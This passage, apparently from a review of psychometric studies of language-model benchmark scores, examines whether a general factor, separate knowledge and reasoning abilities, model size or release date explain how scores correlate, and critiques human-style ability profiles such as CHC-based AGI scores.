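- domain knowledge: ethics and law, health, and miscellaneous facts

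The model failed because its estimates of leftover variance were negative for two of the four abilities, and a variance cannot be negative. Ilić and Gignac then looked for a structure in the data without specifying one in advance. Parallel analysis supported one factor, but a one-factor model fitted poorly, with a TLI of 0.81. A two-factor model fitted somewhat better, with a TLI of 0.87, and its factors correlated at 0.78.

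Ilić and Gignac chose a bifactor model after others had failed. All 12 tests loaded on a general factor, which explained 65.6% of the variance, and the six tests of reading and domain knowledge also loaded on a group factor. Omega hierarchical was 0.94, so the total score was an excellent measure of the general factor. The model fit well by most measures, with a CFI of 0.984, but it allowed three pairs of tests to correlate beyond what the factors explained. Because they chose and adjusted the model using one data set, it needs testing on another.

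A knowledge factor appears here, though it is mixed with reading, as it was in the earlier study. There is no separate factor for reasoning, because a model's score on one maths test predicted its history score about as well as it predicted its score on another maths test. In the published correlations, the six tests of reading and domain knowledge correlate 0.94 with one another on average. The five maths tests, including GSM8K, correlate only 0.64 with one another and 0.66 with the reading and knowledge tests. Some of the maths tests are short and contain more random error, which lowers their correlations. Correcting for this raises the two maths averages to about 0.75 and 0.74, which are still nearly equal.

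The general factor leans towards what the maths tests measure, because only the reading and knowledge tests have a group factor, so it is not neutral between knowledge and reasoning. Its highest loading, 0.96, was on a set of algebra, statistics and econometrics questions. An analyst could instead give the group factor to the other tests, as in the invented example, and the general factor would then look more like knowledge.

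The choice of factor model also affects the apparent role of a language model's size. The number of weights correlated 0.54 with the general factor and only 0.11 with the group factor for reading and knowledge. This is compatible with Burnell and colleagues, who found the strongest link with size for comprehension. The general factor captures most of the effect of size, and the group factor contains only what reading and knowledge tests still share after the general factor is accounted for.

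### Did the tests measure what their labels said?

The failure of the four-ability model does not count against a separate reasoning ability, because HellaSwag, one of the tests of fluid reasoning, was a poor one. Ilić and Gignac classed both HellaSwag and the elementary maths questions as fluid reasoning, but HellaSwag scores correlated only 0.45 with scores on the maths questions and 0.95 with scores on Winogrande, which they classed as reading.

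This is unsurprising given the content of the tests. In one Winogrande item, a man moves a couch from the garage to the backyard to create space, and the model has to decide which of the two places is small. In HellaSwag, the model has to choose the most plausible continuation of a scene. Both tests draw on familiarity with everyday situations, which a model can pick up from ordinary text, while the maths questions require several steps of calculation.

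Random error explains a little of the gap. The maths questions were very hard for these models, which averaged 33% when guessing would have given 25%. The maths test's reliability, a measure of how consistently its questions rank the models, was 0.74. Correcting for unreliability in both tests raises the correlation with HellaSwag from 0.45 to about 0.53, still far below 0.95.

Other analyses also separate HellaSwag from maths. In Burnell and colleagues' study, HellaSwag had almost no loading on reasoning. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026), which analysed individual questions instead of total scores, found that HellaSwag and Winogrande shared a factor for everyday common sense, while GSM8K belonged to a factor for quantitative reasoning.

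The maths tests have their own labelling problem. Ilić and Gignac took two sets of questions from MMLU's elementary mathematics section and labelled one fluid reasoning and the other quantitative knowledge. Scores on the two sets correlated just 0.35, the lowest correlation in the table, so the analysis provides little evidence about whether the labels mark a real difference. A learned procedure may also be enough to solve a school maths problem without novel reasoning.

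Ilić and Gignac themselves describe their fluid tests as acceptable at best and note that none used matrix puzzles. They could also have used text-based tests, such as finding the next letter in a sequence. Their study therefore leaves open whether better tests would reveal a separate reasoning factor.

### Achievement or intelligence?

Even a well-measured general factor might not reflect intelligence. In *Defining intelligence*, Gignac and Szodorai (2024) define intelligence as the maximal capacity to reach a novel goal. Achievement is what someone has attained in a field through teaching or practice. A bar exam measures achievement because the candidates have studied for it.

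Practice can produce very high scores on a task without much wider ability. Most adults can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. Gignac and Szodorai describe two students who reached 68 and 82 digits after about 250 hours of practice. In another experiment, people who trained on digits did not improve at remembering letters. Recalling 82 digits therefore doesn't show that the student had an extraordinary memory in general.

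They argue that AI systems are often like these students, because developers train them on material that overlaps with the tests. They call the resulting performance "artificial achievement", and in 2024 they judged the evidence for it stronger than that for artificial intelligence as they define it. In this report's terms, artificial achievement covers stored knowledge and learned procedures, while intelligence requires novel reasoning.

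Ilić and Gignac rightly leave the question open for their own general factor, because correlations between tests would be high whether some models reasoned better than others or had simply practised more of everything. The novelty requirement is also hard to apply. Gignac and Szodorai would ideally not let test-takers know even what type of question is coming, but a model trained on much of the internet will have met most types. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude nearly every test in the studies above, including those on which the models did badly.

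### Eight skills in 60 models

*IQ Test for LLMs* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026) tested 60 instruction-tuned models on 44 tasks. The models included Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o mini and many smaller ones. The researchers found eight factors, which they treat as skills. Two language models proposed names for the factors based on the tasks with the highest loadings, and the researchers edited those names.

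Several of the skills concern language, such as general language understanding and the reading of long documents. Others concern truthful responses to instructions and social or ethical judgement. Three are relevant to knowledge and reasoning:

| Skill | Tasks with high loadings |
|---|---|
| Specialized domain knowledge | BoolQ (0.84), MedQA (0.80), OpenBookQA (0.68), LegalBench (0.50), GSM8K (0.46) |
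| Faithful summaries and quantitative precision | SQuALITY (0.78), Math (0.49), QuALITY (0.41), GSM8K (0.39) |
| Graduate-level reasoning | GPQA (0.68), synthetic reasoning (0.42), TriviaQA (0.42), Legal-Support (0.40) |

This study's factor names separate knowledge from reasoning more clearly than those in the other two studies, but the tasks that load on each factor are much less clearly separated. BoolQ has the highest loading on domain knowledge, although it asks yes-or-no questions about a passage the model can read. GSM8K, a maths test, loads more on domain knowledge than on quantitative precision. TriviaQA, which consists of trivia questions, loads on graduate-level reasoning as strongly as a test of synthetic reasoning does, but the study's text places it with long-document reading instead, so its position is uncertain. MMLU loads mainly on a factor for judging whether one sentence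 follows from another, at 0.64.

Maimon and colleagues tested whether the factors were stable. They removed a random 30% of the models, five times, and the factors rotated by less than 14 degrees. Leaving out any one task rotated them by no more than 2.4 degrees. With six or seven factors instead of eight, some skills merged or disappeared, while a ninth and tenth added little. These checks show that the eight factors do not depend on a few models or on any one task. They can't show that a factor called reasoning measures reasoning, because a factor can be stable even if its name is wrong.

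The researchers' account of the top models suggests that some of the factors may partly reflect the kinds of practice material developers used. Models from the T0 family did very well on long documents, and their developers had trained them on HotpotQA, SQuAD and XSum, which are among the tasks that define the long-document factor. The leaders in quantitative precision had been trained on artificial maths and logic problems with worked solutions. If that account is right, these factors could fairly be called artificial achievement.

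### Why one study finds one factor and another finds eight

The studies differ in almost every choice that affects the number of factors:

| Study | Models | Tests | How the researchers chose the number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method | Three correlated factors |
| Ilić | 1,232 | 22 | Four rules, which disagreed | One factor |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Parallel analysis, then fit | A general factor and one group factor |
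| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Eigenvalues above 1, and 85% of the variance | Eight uncorrelated factors |

The rule for deciding how many factors to keep can by itself change how many a study finds. Maimon and colleagues wanted their factors to explain 85% of the variance. In Ilić's data, one factor would have met that target, since the first explained 85.4%. Burnell and colleagues' three factors explained 82%, so they would have needed a fourth to meet it. The eigenvalue rule also lets weaker factors through as tests are added. With 12 tests, a factor must explain more than 8.3% of the total variance to be kept, but with 44 it must explain only more than 2.3%.

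Researchers also disagree about when a second factor is worth keeping. Three of the four rules Ilić used to choose the number of factors indicated one, while the fourth, parallel analysis, indicated two. Ilić rejected the second factor partly because it correlated 0.8 with the first and partly because only TruthfulQA loaded mainly on it. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) argues that adding factors would be futile because they would correlate almost perfectly. But a correlation of 0.8 leaves 36% of the variance in one factor unexplained by the other. Broad abilities in people typically correlate at 0.60 to 0.65, according to Gignac and Szodorai, and psychologists keep them separate.

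Maimon and colleagues instead used an orthogonal rotation. Ilić points out that this rules out a general factor from the start, because it spreads whatever all the tests share over the separate factors. The eight skills they found are therefore not evidence against a general ability.

The factors a study finds also depend on the tests it includes. Burnell and colleagues found a language-modelling factor because they had four tests of language modelling, whereas the studies based on the leaderboard had none. Ilić began with 60 tests but dropped those on which many models did no better than guessing. Only one of the remaining 22 was a maths test, and most of the others covered subjects such as marketing, virology and world religions. These tests involved so little reasoning that a separate reasoning factor could hardly have appeared.

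The choice of models also affects which abilities separate. Burnell and colleagues included models with and without instruction tuning, which separated language modelling from reasoning in their results. Every model in the study by Maimon and colleagues had been instruction-tuned, so that contrast can't appear there.

More recent analyses of a few prominent benchmarks tend to find one large factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a factor that explains 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. In Krakauer's analysis of 19 models and five benchmarks, the first component explains 90%. The second explains 7% and contrasts the school maths of GSM8K and a programming test with harder mathematics and graduate-level science, so it does not separate knowledge from reasoning either.

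### Correlations within and across categories

A simpler approach is to skip the factors and check whether benchmarks correlate more strongly with others of the same kind than with those of different kinds. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, sorted its benchmarks into maths, coding, reasoning and other. It then calculated rank correlations, which compare the order of the models on two benchmarks, not the gaps between their scores. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

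The categories therefore make a modest difference. Epoch AI emphasizes how close the two figures are and uses this to justify its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The index's median correlation with its component benchmarks is 0.90, but the lowest is 0.46, so it is a poor guide to at least one of them.

These figures cover much newer models than the early factor analyses did, but they don't directly test the distinction between knowledge and reasoning. None of the four categories is knowledge, and maths, coding and reasoning could all draw on the same ability. Some of the correlations are also based on as few as five models. Epoch AI adds that the range of release dates has a large effect on the correlations. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models released so far apart will rank in much the same order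 on almost any test.

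## Does the general factor measure ability, or model size and release date?

Newer language models do better than older ones at almost everything, and large models do better than small ones, so scores on any two benchmarks will tend to rise together in a sample that mixes them. Krakauer distinguishes two meanings of "general factor": a statistical summary of correlated scores, and a single capacity that causes them to correlate. Factor analyses of benchmarks have mostly found a strong general factor in the statistical sense, but they don't establish what produces it.

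### Rival explanations

The general factor may reflect a single underlying ability. Charles Spearman, who described the positive manifold in people in 1904, thought of *g* as a kind of mental energy, and Arthur Jensen later linked it to processing speed or the efficiency of the brain. The equivalent in a language model might be a general skill at working out what a text implies, which would help with both history questions and logic puzzles.

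A common cause such as size or release date could produce the same correlations, as size did in the invented example with four tests.

Godfrey Thomson's sampling theory, from 1916, holds that every test draws on many small components, and that tests correlate because they share some of them. It requires neither a general ability nor an outside cause. Suppose language models have 1,000 small skills, such as carrying a digit or working out whom a pronoun refers to, and the skills vary independently from model to model. If each test depends equally on a random 800 of them, any two tests share about 640, so their correlation is about 640/800, or 0.8. Factor analysis would find a strong general factor, though nothing in the models corresponds to it. Mutualism, which also requires no common cause, holds that improvement in one ability leads to improvement in others. In a language model, this would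 happen during training, for instance if a model that already knows some chemistry learns more from worked chemistry problems.

Finally, developers may improve everything at once, as in the earlier example of company budgets. Companies want to sell one model for many purposes, so they collect training material for maths, programming, law and many other subjects.

These explanations can all be partly true. Adjusting scores for model size or release date tests only the common-cause explanation, and even that result needs careful interpretation. If psychologists gave the same tests to children aged 5 to 15, age would account for much of the general factor. Removing the effect of age would leave the differences among children of the same age, but it would not show that older children only seem to reason better. Similarly, a general factor that rises with model size may be a real ability that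 larger models have more of.

### Subtracting the effect of size

Kearns studied size in a sample of 4,395 freely downloadable models, which ranged from under 1 billion weights to over 140 billion. The scores came from 19 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard. When researchers assembled this collection, no language model had beaten the average human rater on any of its tasks. The 19 tasks include keeping track of objects as people swap them and recognizing sarcasm.

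The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. For each task, Kearns then fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from the logarithm of its size, and subtracted the prediction. Size explained between 12% and 52% of the variance, depending on the task. After the subtraction, the average correlation was 0.48, and the largest eigenvalue had fallen by a fifth, from 11.70 to 9.34. Size therefore accounts for some, but not most, of the positive correlation between tasks in this sample.

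Kearns also built size into the factor model itself and called the result the structured capabilities model. It keeps the common-factor equation and adds another for the abilities:

*f* = *w* log *n* + *u*

Here *n* is the number of weights in a language model, *w* lists how strongly each ability rises with size, and *u* is the part of each ability that size doesn't explain. Two models of the same size can differ in ability because their *u* can differ.

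The model also allows for limits on the scores. Guessing on a two-option task gives about 50%, and no score can exceed 100%, so a straight line describes progress poorly. Apart from constants, Kearns replaced each score *s* with log((*s* − *c*)/(1 − *s*)), where *c* is the score from guessing. On a two-option task, this turns 75% into 0 and 90% into about 1.4, and it spreads scores near either limit much further apart.

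Kearns kept five factors, most of the common variance being in the largest two or three:

| Scores | Is size in the model? | Shares of the common variance |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 72% and 16% for the two largest factors |
| Transformed | No | 41%, 37% and 14% for the three largest |
| Transformed | Yes | 41%, 36% and 14% for the three largest |

The middle row shows that the dominant factor had already split when Kearns transformed the scores, before adding size to the statistical model. Adding size then changed almost nothing. This counts against Kearns's conclusion, based on comparing the top and bottom rows, that the dominant factor was an illusion and mostly a proxy for size. The statistical model also lets the factors correlate, so there could still be a general ability above them, as *g* is above the broad abilities in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model. Even in the top row, size explained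 only 47% of the variance in the dominant factor.

Adding size improved the AIC and BIC, two statistics that favor a statistical model that makes the data more probable but penalize each extra quantity it estimates. This shows that size helps predict scores, which nobody disputes. But adding size slightly worsened the measures of how closely the model reproduces the correlations. With transformed scores, the CFI fell from 0.984 to 0.978 and the RMSEA rose from 0.062 to 0.068, although both are still acceptable. Size probably also affects some tasks in ways that the five abilities don't capture.

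In a second experiment, Kearns left out one task at a time, estimated each language model's abilities from the other 18, and used those estimates to predict scores on the missing task. To test extrapolation, Kearns fitted the predictions to the lowest 80% of scores and tested them on the highest 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured capabilities model, 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for size alone. The structured model's advantage over principal components could easily be chance (*p* = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single task, which involved working out when someone could have done something.

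The poor result for size alone is more informative, because abilities that only reflected size should not have predicted performance on a new task so much better than size did. The gap is limited evidence, though, because the number of weights leaves out how much text a model learned from, and a fuller measure of scale might have predicted better. The sample also included many near-copies of the same models, which tend to share strengths and weaknesses across tasks.

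Of the three largest factors, one covers counting, simple formulas and film recommendations, and its scores start to rise in fairly small models. Another combines logical deduction with sarcasm and jokes. The third covers tasks that require tracking a situation over many steps, and its scores are high mainly in the largest models. These factors don't divide into knowledge and reasoning, but BIG-Bench Hard contains few tests of factual knowledge, so a knowledge factor had little chance to appear.

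### Subtracting the effect of release date

Companies rarely publish the size of their leading models, so researchers studying them adjust for release date instead. Newer models are usually trained with more computation, newer data and better methods, and adjusting for release date removes the effects of all three together.

Krakauer did this with the 19 models and five benchmarks mentioned earlier: MMLU, GSM8K, the competition maths of MATH, the programming test HumanEval, and the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond. Release date explained between 47% (GSM8K) and 72% (GPQA) of the variance in scores. After Krakauer subtracted a straight-line time trend from each benchmark's scores, the first component explained 77% of the variance, down from 90%. All ten correlations between benchmarks were still positive, averaging 0.71, and parallel analysis still kept one component.

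In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) used a larger and much newer sample from a public leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. The sample covered 12 benchmarks and 421 configurations, where a configuration is a model at one setting for how much it reasons before answering. Four of the benchmarks, which Zhu calls economic, imitate paid work or tasks that require using software. Companies and regulators may rely on scores from such benchmarks, and Zhu wanted to know whether these scores add anything to a general index. The main results use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

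Parallel analysis again kept a single factor. The first eigenvalue was 9.53 out of a possible 12, and the second was 0.91, well below the 1.57 that random data can produce. A single factor accounts for all of the common variance by definition, so Zhu extracted three to measure the first one's share. The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the common variance, and release date explained about half of the variation in its scores. After Zhu adjusted every benchmark for release date, the first factor's share fell to 59.6%.

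The 95% interval for this drop of 14.9 percentage points runs from −5.3 to 32.7, so the data are compatible with a large effect of date, no effect, or a small rise in the first factor's share. Before seeing the data, Zhu had predicted a drop of at least 15 points, and reported that the prediction failed. Zhu had based that threshold on a misreading of Kearns, where the fall from 72% to 41% was the effect of size, and corrects this in an appendix.

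The first factor's share before the adjustment for date is no more stable. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the first factor had 90.2% of the common variance, and the drop after the adjustment grew to 24.1 points. Using the models' ranks instead of their scores raised the share by 20 points, to 94.5%, a larger change than the adjustment made in the main analysis. The number of factors is more stable, since parallel analysis kept one factor both before and after the adjustment.

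Both studies subtracted a linear trend in release date, so if progress sped up or slowed down during the period, some of the effect of date is still in the scores. But the general factor remained in both, and neither study supports the idea that it reflects only when each model came out.

### What is left without the general factor?

There could still be a smaller division between knowledge and reasoning alongside a dominant general factor. Krakauer looked for one by subtracting the first component from the scores on the five benchmarks and correlating the remainders. The remainders for MATH and GPQA correlated at 0.59, and Krakauer calls these two benchmarks a reasoning group. Those for GSM8K and HumanEval correlated at 0.53, and he describes these two as tests of carrying out known steps. MMLU, the benchmark closest to a test of knowledge, did not group with either pair.

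Correlations between the groups were strongly negative, for example −0.80 for GSM8K and GPQA, and the average over all ten pairs was −0.24. Removing the first component is enough to produce an average close to this. All five benchmarks have nearly the same weight in that component, so once it is removed, each model's five remainders must add up to almost zero. When five remainders have equal variances and always add up to zero, their average correlation *r* must satisfy 5 + 20*r* = 0, which gives −0.25. Krakauer takes the negative correlations as a sign of trade-offs, in which a model gains one ability at the expense of another, but the average would have been nearly the same whether or not such trade-offs exist.

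The pairs may reflect difficulty, since this arithmetic does not produce them. GSM8K and HumanEval are the easier tests, and leading models approached full marks on them sooner. MATH and GPQA continued to separate the leading models for longer. Two tests that are easy for the same models will produce similar results even if they require different abilities. The link between MATH and GPQA also weakened over time. The correlation between their remainders was 0.92 among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 0.13 among seven released in the following six months.

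Zhu's three factors offer another place to look, although no rule for choosing the number of factors selected three. These are the loadings of six benchmarks after the adjustment for date:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Professional work | 0.84 | 0.13 | −0.04 |
| AA-Omniscience | Broad factual knowledge | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
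| IFBench | Following precise instructions | −0.13 | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert academic questions | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| CritPt | Research problems in physics | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.99 |

Zhu describes the factors as practical work, academic knowledge, and physics with hard reasoning. The label "academic knowledge" fits poorly, because the benchmark with the second-highest loading on that factor tests whether a model follows instructions. AA-Omniscience, the most direct test of stored knowledge in the set, loads on the practical work factor instead. The third factor mostly reflects one benchmark, CritPt, on which most models scored close to zero, so it may mainly separate the few models that could solve any of the problems from the rest.

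AA-Omniscience may load on the work factor because its score depends on restraint as well as knowledge. Models gain points for correct answers and lose points for wrong ones, so to score well they must avoid answering when unsure. The same restraint could help with long tasks, where an early false assumption can spoil the result.

Newer data may allow a better test. Artificial Analysis (2026), the company behind the leaderboard, says in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* that it now counts accuracy on AA-Omniscience separately from the avoidance of false answers. It also replaced Humanity's Last Exam with a version in which half the questions test knowledge and half test reasoning. Separate scores for the two halves, across many models, would distinguish knowledge from reasoning better than any of the benchmarks Zhu analysed. But the new index drops GDPval and two other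 benchmarks from Zhu's set, which will make the analysis harder to repeat on later models.

### Did reasoning models split the general factor?

Krakauer argues that the general factor rose and then fell. The argument depends on dividing the models by release date and analysing each period separately, here with the four benchmarks other than GPQA:

| Period | Models | Variance explained by the first component |
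|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last period begins with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and, later, DeepSeek R1. In Krakauer's account, a second component then separates deep search, at which reasoning models excel, from broad recall. This would be the closest thing yet to a split between reasoning and knowledge.

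But the last period contains only four models. With so few models, the first component of four unrelated tests would explain about 60% of the variance on average, so a figure of 64% can't show that a second ability appeared. Krakauer acknowledges that parallel analysis is impossible with this sample and calls the split descriptive. In every sample large enough to test, parallel analysis rejected a second component. The description of the second component also counts GPQA as a test of deep search, although GPQA was not one of the four benchmarks analyzed.

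The decline between the two middle periods has slightly better support. With GPQA included and seven models in each period, the first component fell from 92% to 77%. Krakauer attributes this to companies taking different approaches, such as training some models specially for programming. Another explanation is that the tests became too easy. Average scores rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, and correlations weaken as scores approach the maximum.

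Zhu's July 2026 sample is better for detecting a split because it has many more models and includes versions with and without long reasoning. The first principal component still explained 79.4% of the variance, and no second factor passed parallel analysis. If the arrival of reasoning models did separate two abilities, the separation was too small to show up clearly on these 12 benchmarks two years later.

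### Does more than one factor help predict scores?

With only 96 configurations, parallel analysis could miss a real but modest second factor. Zhu also removed one benchmark, summarized the remaining 11 in different ways, and tested how well each summary predicted scores on the missing one. To keep the comparison fair, Zhu tested each prediction on configurations that had not been used to estimate the factors or fit the prediction.

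For the four economic benchmarks, the results were:

| Information used | Variance explained in the missing benchmark |
|---|---|
| Release date and available measures of size | 46% |
| Average score on the other 11 benchmarks | 77% |
| Three factors from the other 11 benchmarks | 81% |

The large gap between the first two rows is evidence that general performance reflects more than release date and size. Two models released on the same date can differ greatly, and their scores on other benchmarks help predict which will do better on a new one. However, the measures of size are incomplete, so the first row probably understates what full information about scale could predict.

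Using three factors instead of one average improves predictions slightly, and the improvement is unlikely to be chance. The average squared error fell by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on scores with a variance of 1. It fell on all four economic benchmarks, though the interval for one included zero. The three factors also predicted seven of the eight other benchmarks better than the average did, so the information the average leaves out is not specific to economic tasks.

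These figures come from ridge regression, which predicts a score from a weighted sum and keeps the weights small. Elastic net, a similar linear method, gave nearly the same improvement. The result reversed when Zhu used random forests or gradient boosting, which combine many decision trees. Each tree splits the language models into groups, such as those above and below some level on a factor. Using three factors instead of one average raised the squared error by 0.23 for random forests and 0.18 for gradient boosting.

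Zhu gives more weight to the linear methods because they predicted better to begin with. This is reasonable because tree-based methods need a lot of data, and 96 configurations leave few in each group. Still, the evidence would be stronger if the benefit didn't depend on the method.

Even if the benefit is real, it doesn't show that models have three abilities. An average gives all 11 benchmarks the same weight, whereas a three-factor model can give more weight to those that most resemble the missing one. For instance, a programming test is easier to predict from other programming tests. When predicting each of the four economic benchmarks, Zhu kept the other three in the data, and notes that removing all four together would have been a sharper test. The improvement was even larger with four factors, so the result isn't evidence for three in particular.

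### One deep ability or many separate efforts?

Neither size nor date fully explains the general factor, which may reflect one ability or developers' separate work on many abilities. Epoch AI's 2025 post *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes these as two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves it gets a model that is better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want all of these abilities and developers work on each one.

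DeepMind's AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early language models, by contrast, learned to predict ordinary text and then beat specialized systems at many language tasks they hadn't been individually trained for.

The post examines a principal component analysis of the scores behind Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. The first component explains about half the variance, and every benchmark has a positive weight. That share is well below the 90% in Krakauer's analysis, but the index covers 39 benchmarks, including tests of vision and computer use. Epoch AI estimated the many missing scores from the five most similar models, which may have strengthened patterns already in the data.

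A second component is borderline in parallel analysis. It gives positive weights to tests in which a model does office work, operates a computer or builds a factory in a video game. It gives negative weights to tests of video understanding, visual physics puzzles and the hardest level of a research maths benchmark. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that score lowest are all from OpenAI, so the post calls it "Claudiness".

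Epoch AI treats this as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on programming and multi-step tasks. If one deep ability governed everything, that effort should have made Claude equally strong in advanced maths, but at the time it didn't. Epoch AI also mentions that developers were spending heavily on specialized training material, which would be less necessary if progress in one field carried over fully to others. But developers might buy such material even if it improved performance well beyond its own field.

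A difference between companies persisted into 2026. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the overall index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra set a record of 170 on the maths version of the index, but scored 164 on the software engineering version, where Fable scored 167. These gaps are small, and both models were near the top in software engineering. A general factor with some specialization by company describes these results better than either of the two worlds in its pure form.

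The companies here don't differ mainly in knowledge versus reasoning, since both ends of Claudiness include tasks that require reasoning and neither consists of tests of factual knowledge. If the contingent world is closer to the truth, models may have many partly independent abilities, and there is no particular reason to expect the main division to be between stored knowledge and novel reasoning. Under Thomson's theory, an intermediate view, training on one kind of task would improve performance on others to the extent that they share components.

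In the deep world, a model with a high general score should also do well on tasks that developers have not prepared for, while in the contingent world its performance could drop sharply. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models did tasks from Epoch AI's own work to the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's index. This result fits the contingent world, but it would also occur if the tasks were simply harder than the benchmarks.

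Epoch AI proposes a more direct test: finding an unusual benchmark that no model has trained on and checking whether its scores follow the general component. But outsiders don't know what the training data contained, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which leading models do badly also attract more attention, which could make failures to generalize look more common than they are. A strong correlation on a well-chosen test would favour the deep world, but a weak one would be harder to interpret because the test might also be unreliable or depend on a narrow skill, such as reading an unfamiliar format.

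## What do ability profiles borrowed from human psychology show?

In factor analysis, researchers start from scores and then work out what the factors mean. They can also decide first which abilities matter and then score models on each one. This produces a capability profile, a set of separate scores instead of a single total. Some researchers give models a test for each ability, while others rate existing questions by the abilities needed to answer them.

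These profiles score knowledge and reasoning separately because their designers chose to, so the separate scores alone can't show that the two are separate abilities. A profile's value depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure.

FAC²E, an early attempt that Xiaoqiang Wang and colleagues published in 2024, split a model's work on a question into steps. It scored how well the model recalled relevant knowledge (the crystallized step) separately from how well it used that knowledge (the fluid step). The models shared a weakness in using what they had recalled.

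### Ten areas worth ten points each

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, applied the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model much more fully. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Ten areas, each worth 10%, make up the total:

| Area | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
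|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Give the shape of a molecule | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve an algebra problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Draw a conclusion from several premises | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
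| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses of a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy a text quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

On-the-spot reasoning means solving problems that learned habits and schemas can't solve alone, which is close to novel reasoning. GPT-4 therefore has the profile that Cattell's distinction would predict for a system with much knowledge and little fluid ability. In GPT-5, two years later, most of the gap between knowledge and reasoning had closed. The reasoning score rose by seven points, more than in any other area, while the knowledge score rose by one of the two points still available. In reasoning, GPT-5 missed two of the four points for discovering rules from examples and the single point for adapting to a rule that changes without warning.

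GPT-5's lowest score was for long-term memory storage, which is separate from knowledge and reasoning and measures the ability to learn from recent experience and retain it. Both models scored zero. A person who had never been able to form new memories would know little, but a language model can know a great deal without this ability because its knowledge comes from training. The human categories also make it easy to miss a split within knowledge. GPT-5 scored 9 out of 10 for general knowledge but 0 out of 4 for avoiding invented facts, which counts under retrieval.

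These scores are expert judgements more than measurements. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks but supply no fixed set of questions, and they expect different graders to reach different totals. They advise graders to reword questions in case a model has trained on close copies. Both models are also old now. Two profiles are too few to calculate whether scores in the ten areas rise and fall together, so the table can't show whether the areas are distinct abilities in language models.

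### Who chooses the weights?

The CHC model supplies a list of abilities but no weights for an AI score. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that researchers still have to choose how to adapt human tests, how much each area counts and how to combine them. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also draws on the CHC model but gives half the total to sensory and motor ability. A system with no body that was perfect at everything else would score 50% on that measure, but could score 100% on the one from Hendrycks and colleagues, which leaves out physical skills.

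Equal weights also favour learned abilities. Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics together count for 30% of the score, and psychologists class much of what these three areas cover as crystallized ability. Reasoning counts for 10%. GPT-5 earned 29 of the 30 points in the first three areas and 7 of the 10 for reasoning.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the averaging itself, because it lets a strength in one area make up for a complete failure in another. Fourati replaces the average with a family of means:

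*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ)/*n*)^(1/*p*)

The *s* values are the scores in the *n* areas, and *p* controls how much high scores can offset low ones. For scores of 90 and 10, the ordinary average (*p* = 1) is 50, the geometric mean (the limit as *p* approaches 0) is 30 and the harmonic mean (*p* = −1) is 18. When the total is averaged over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, GPT-5's falls to 24% and GPT-4's to 7%.

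Fourati is right that an average hides failures, but the new figure is no less arbitrary than the average. A single zero would reduce the geometric mean to zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing them with 1%, which is still a very low score, would give about 39%. Fourati also notes that 24% is closer to GPT-5's results on a hard puzzle benchmark than the ordinary average is, but percentages on different tests have no common scale.

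Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They call equal weighting one of many reasonable choices, warn that the total could mislead, and recommend publishing the whole profile. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) shortens the profile from ten areas to two dimensions and assigns vision and hearing to neither. This reduction is based on theory, and testing it would require scores from many models.

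### The same ability in text and in pictures

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* introduced NeuroCognition, a benchmark adapted from three tests that psychologists use with people:

- **Matrix puzzles**, the usual test of fluid ability, with grids of figures or of short strings of characters.
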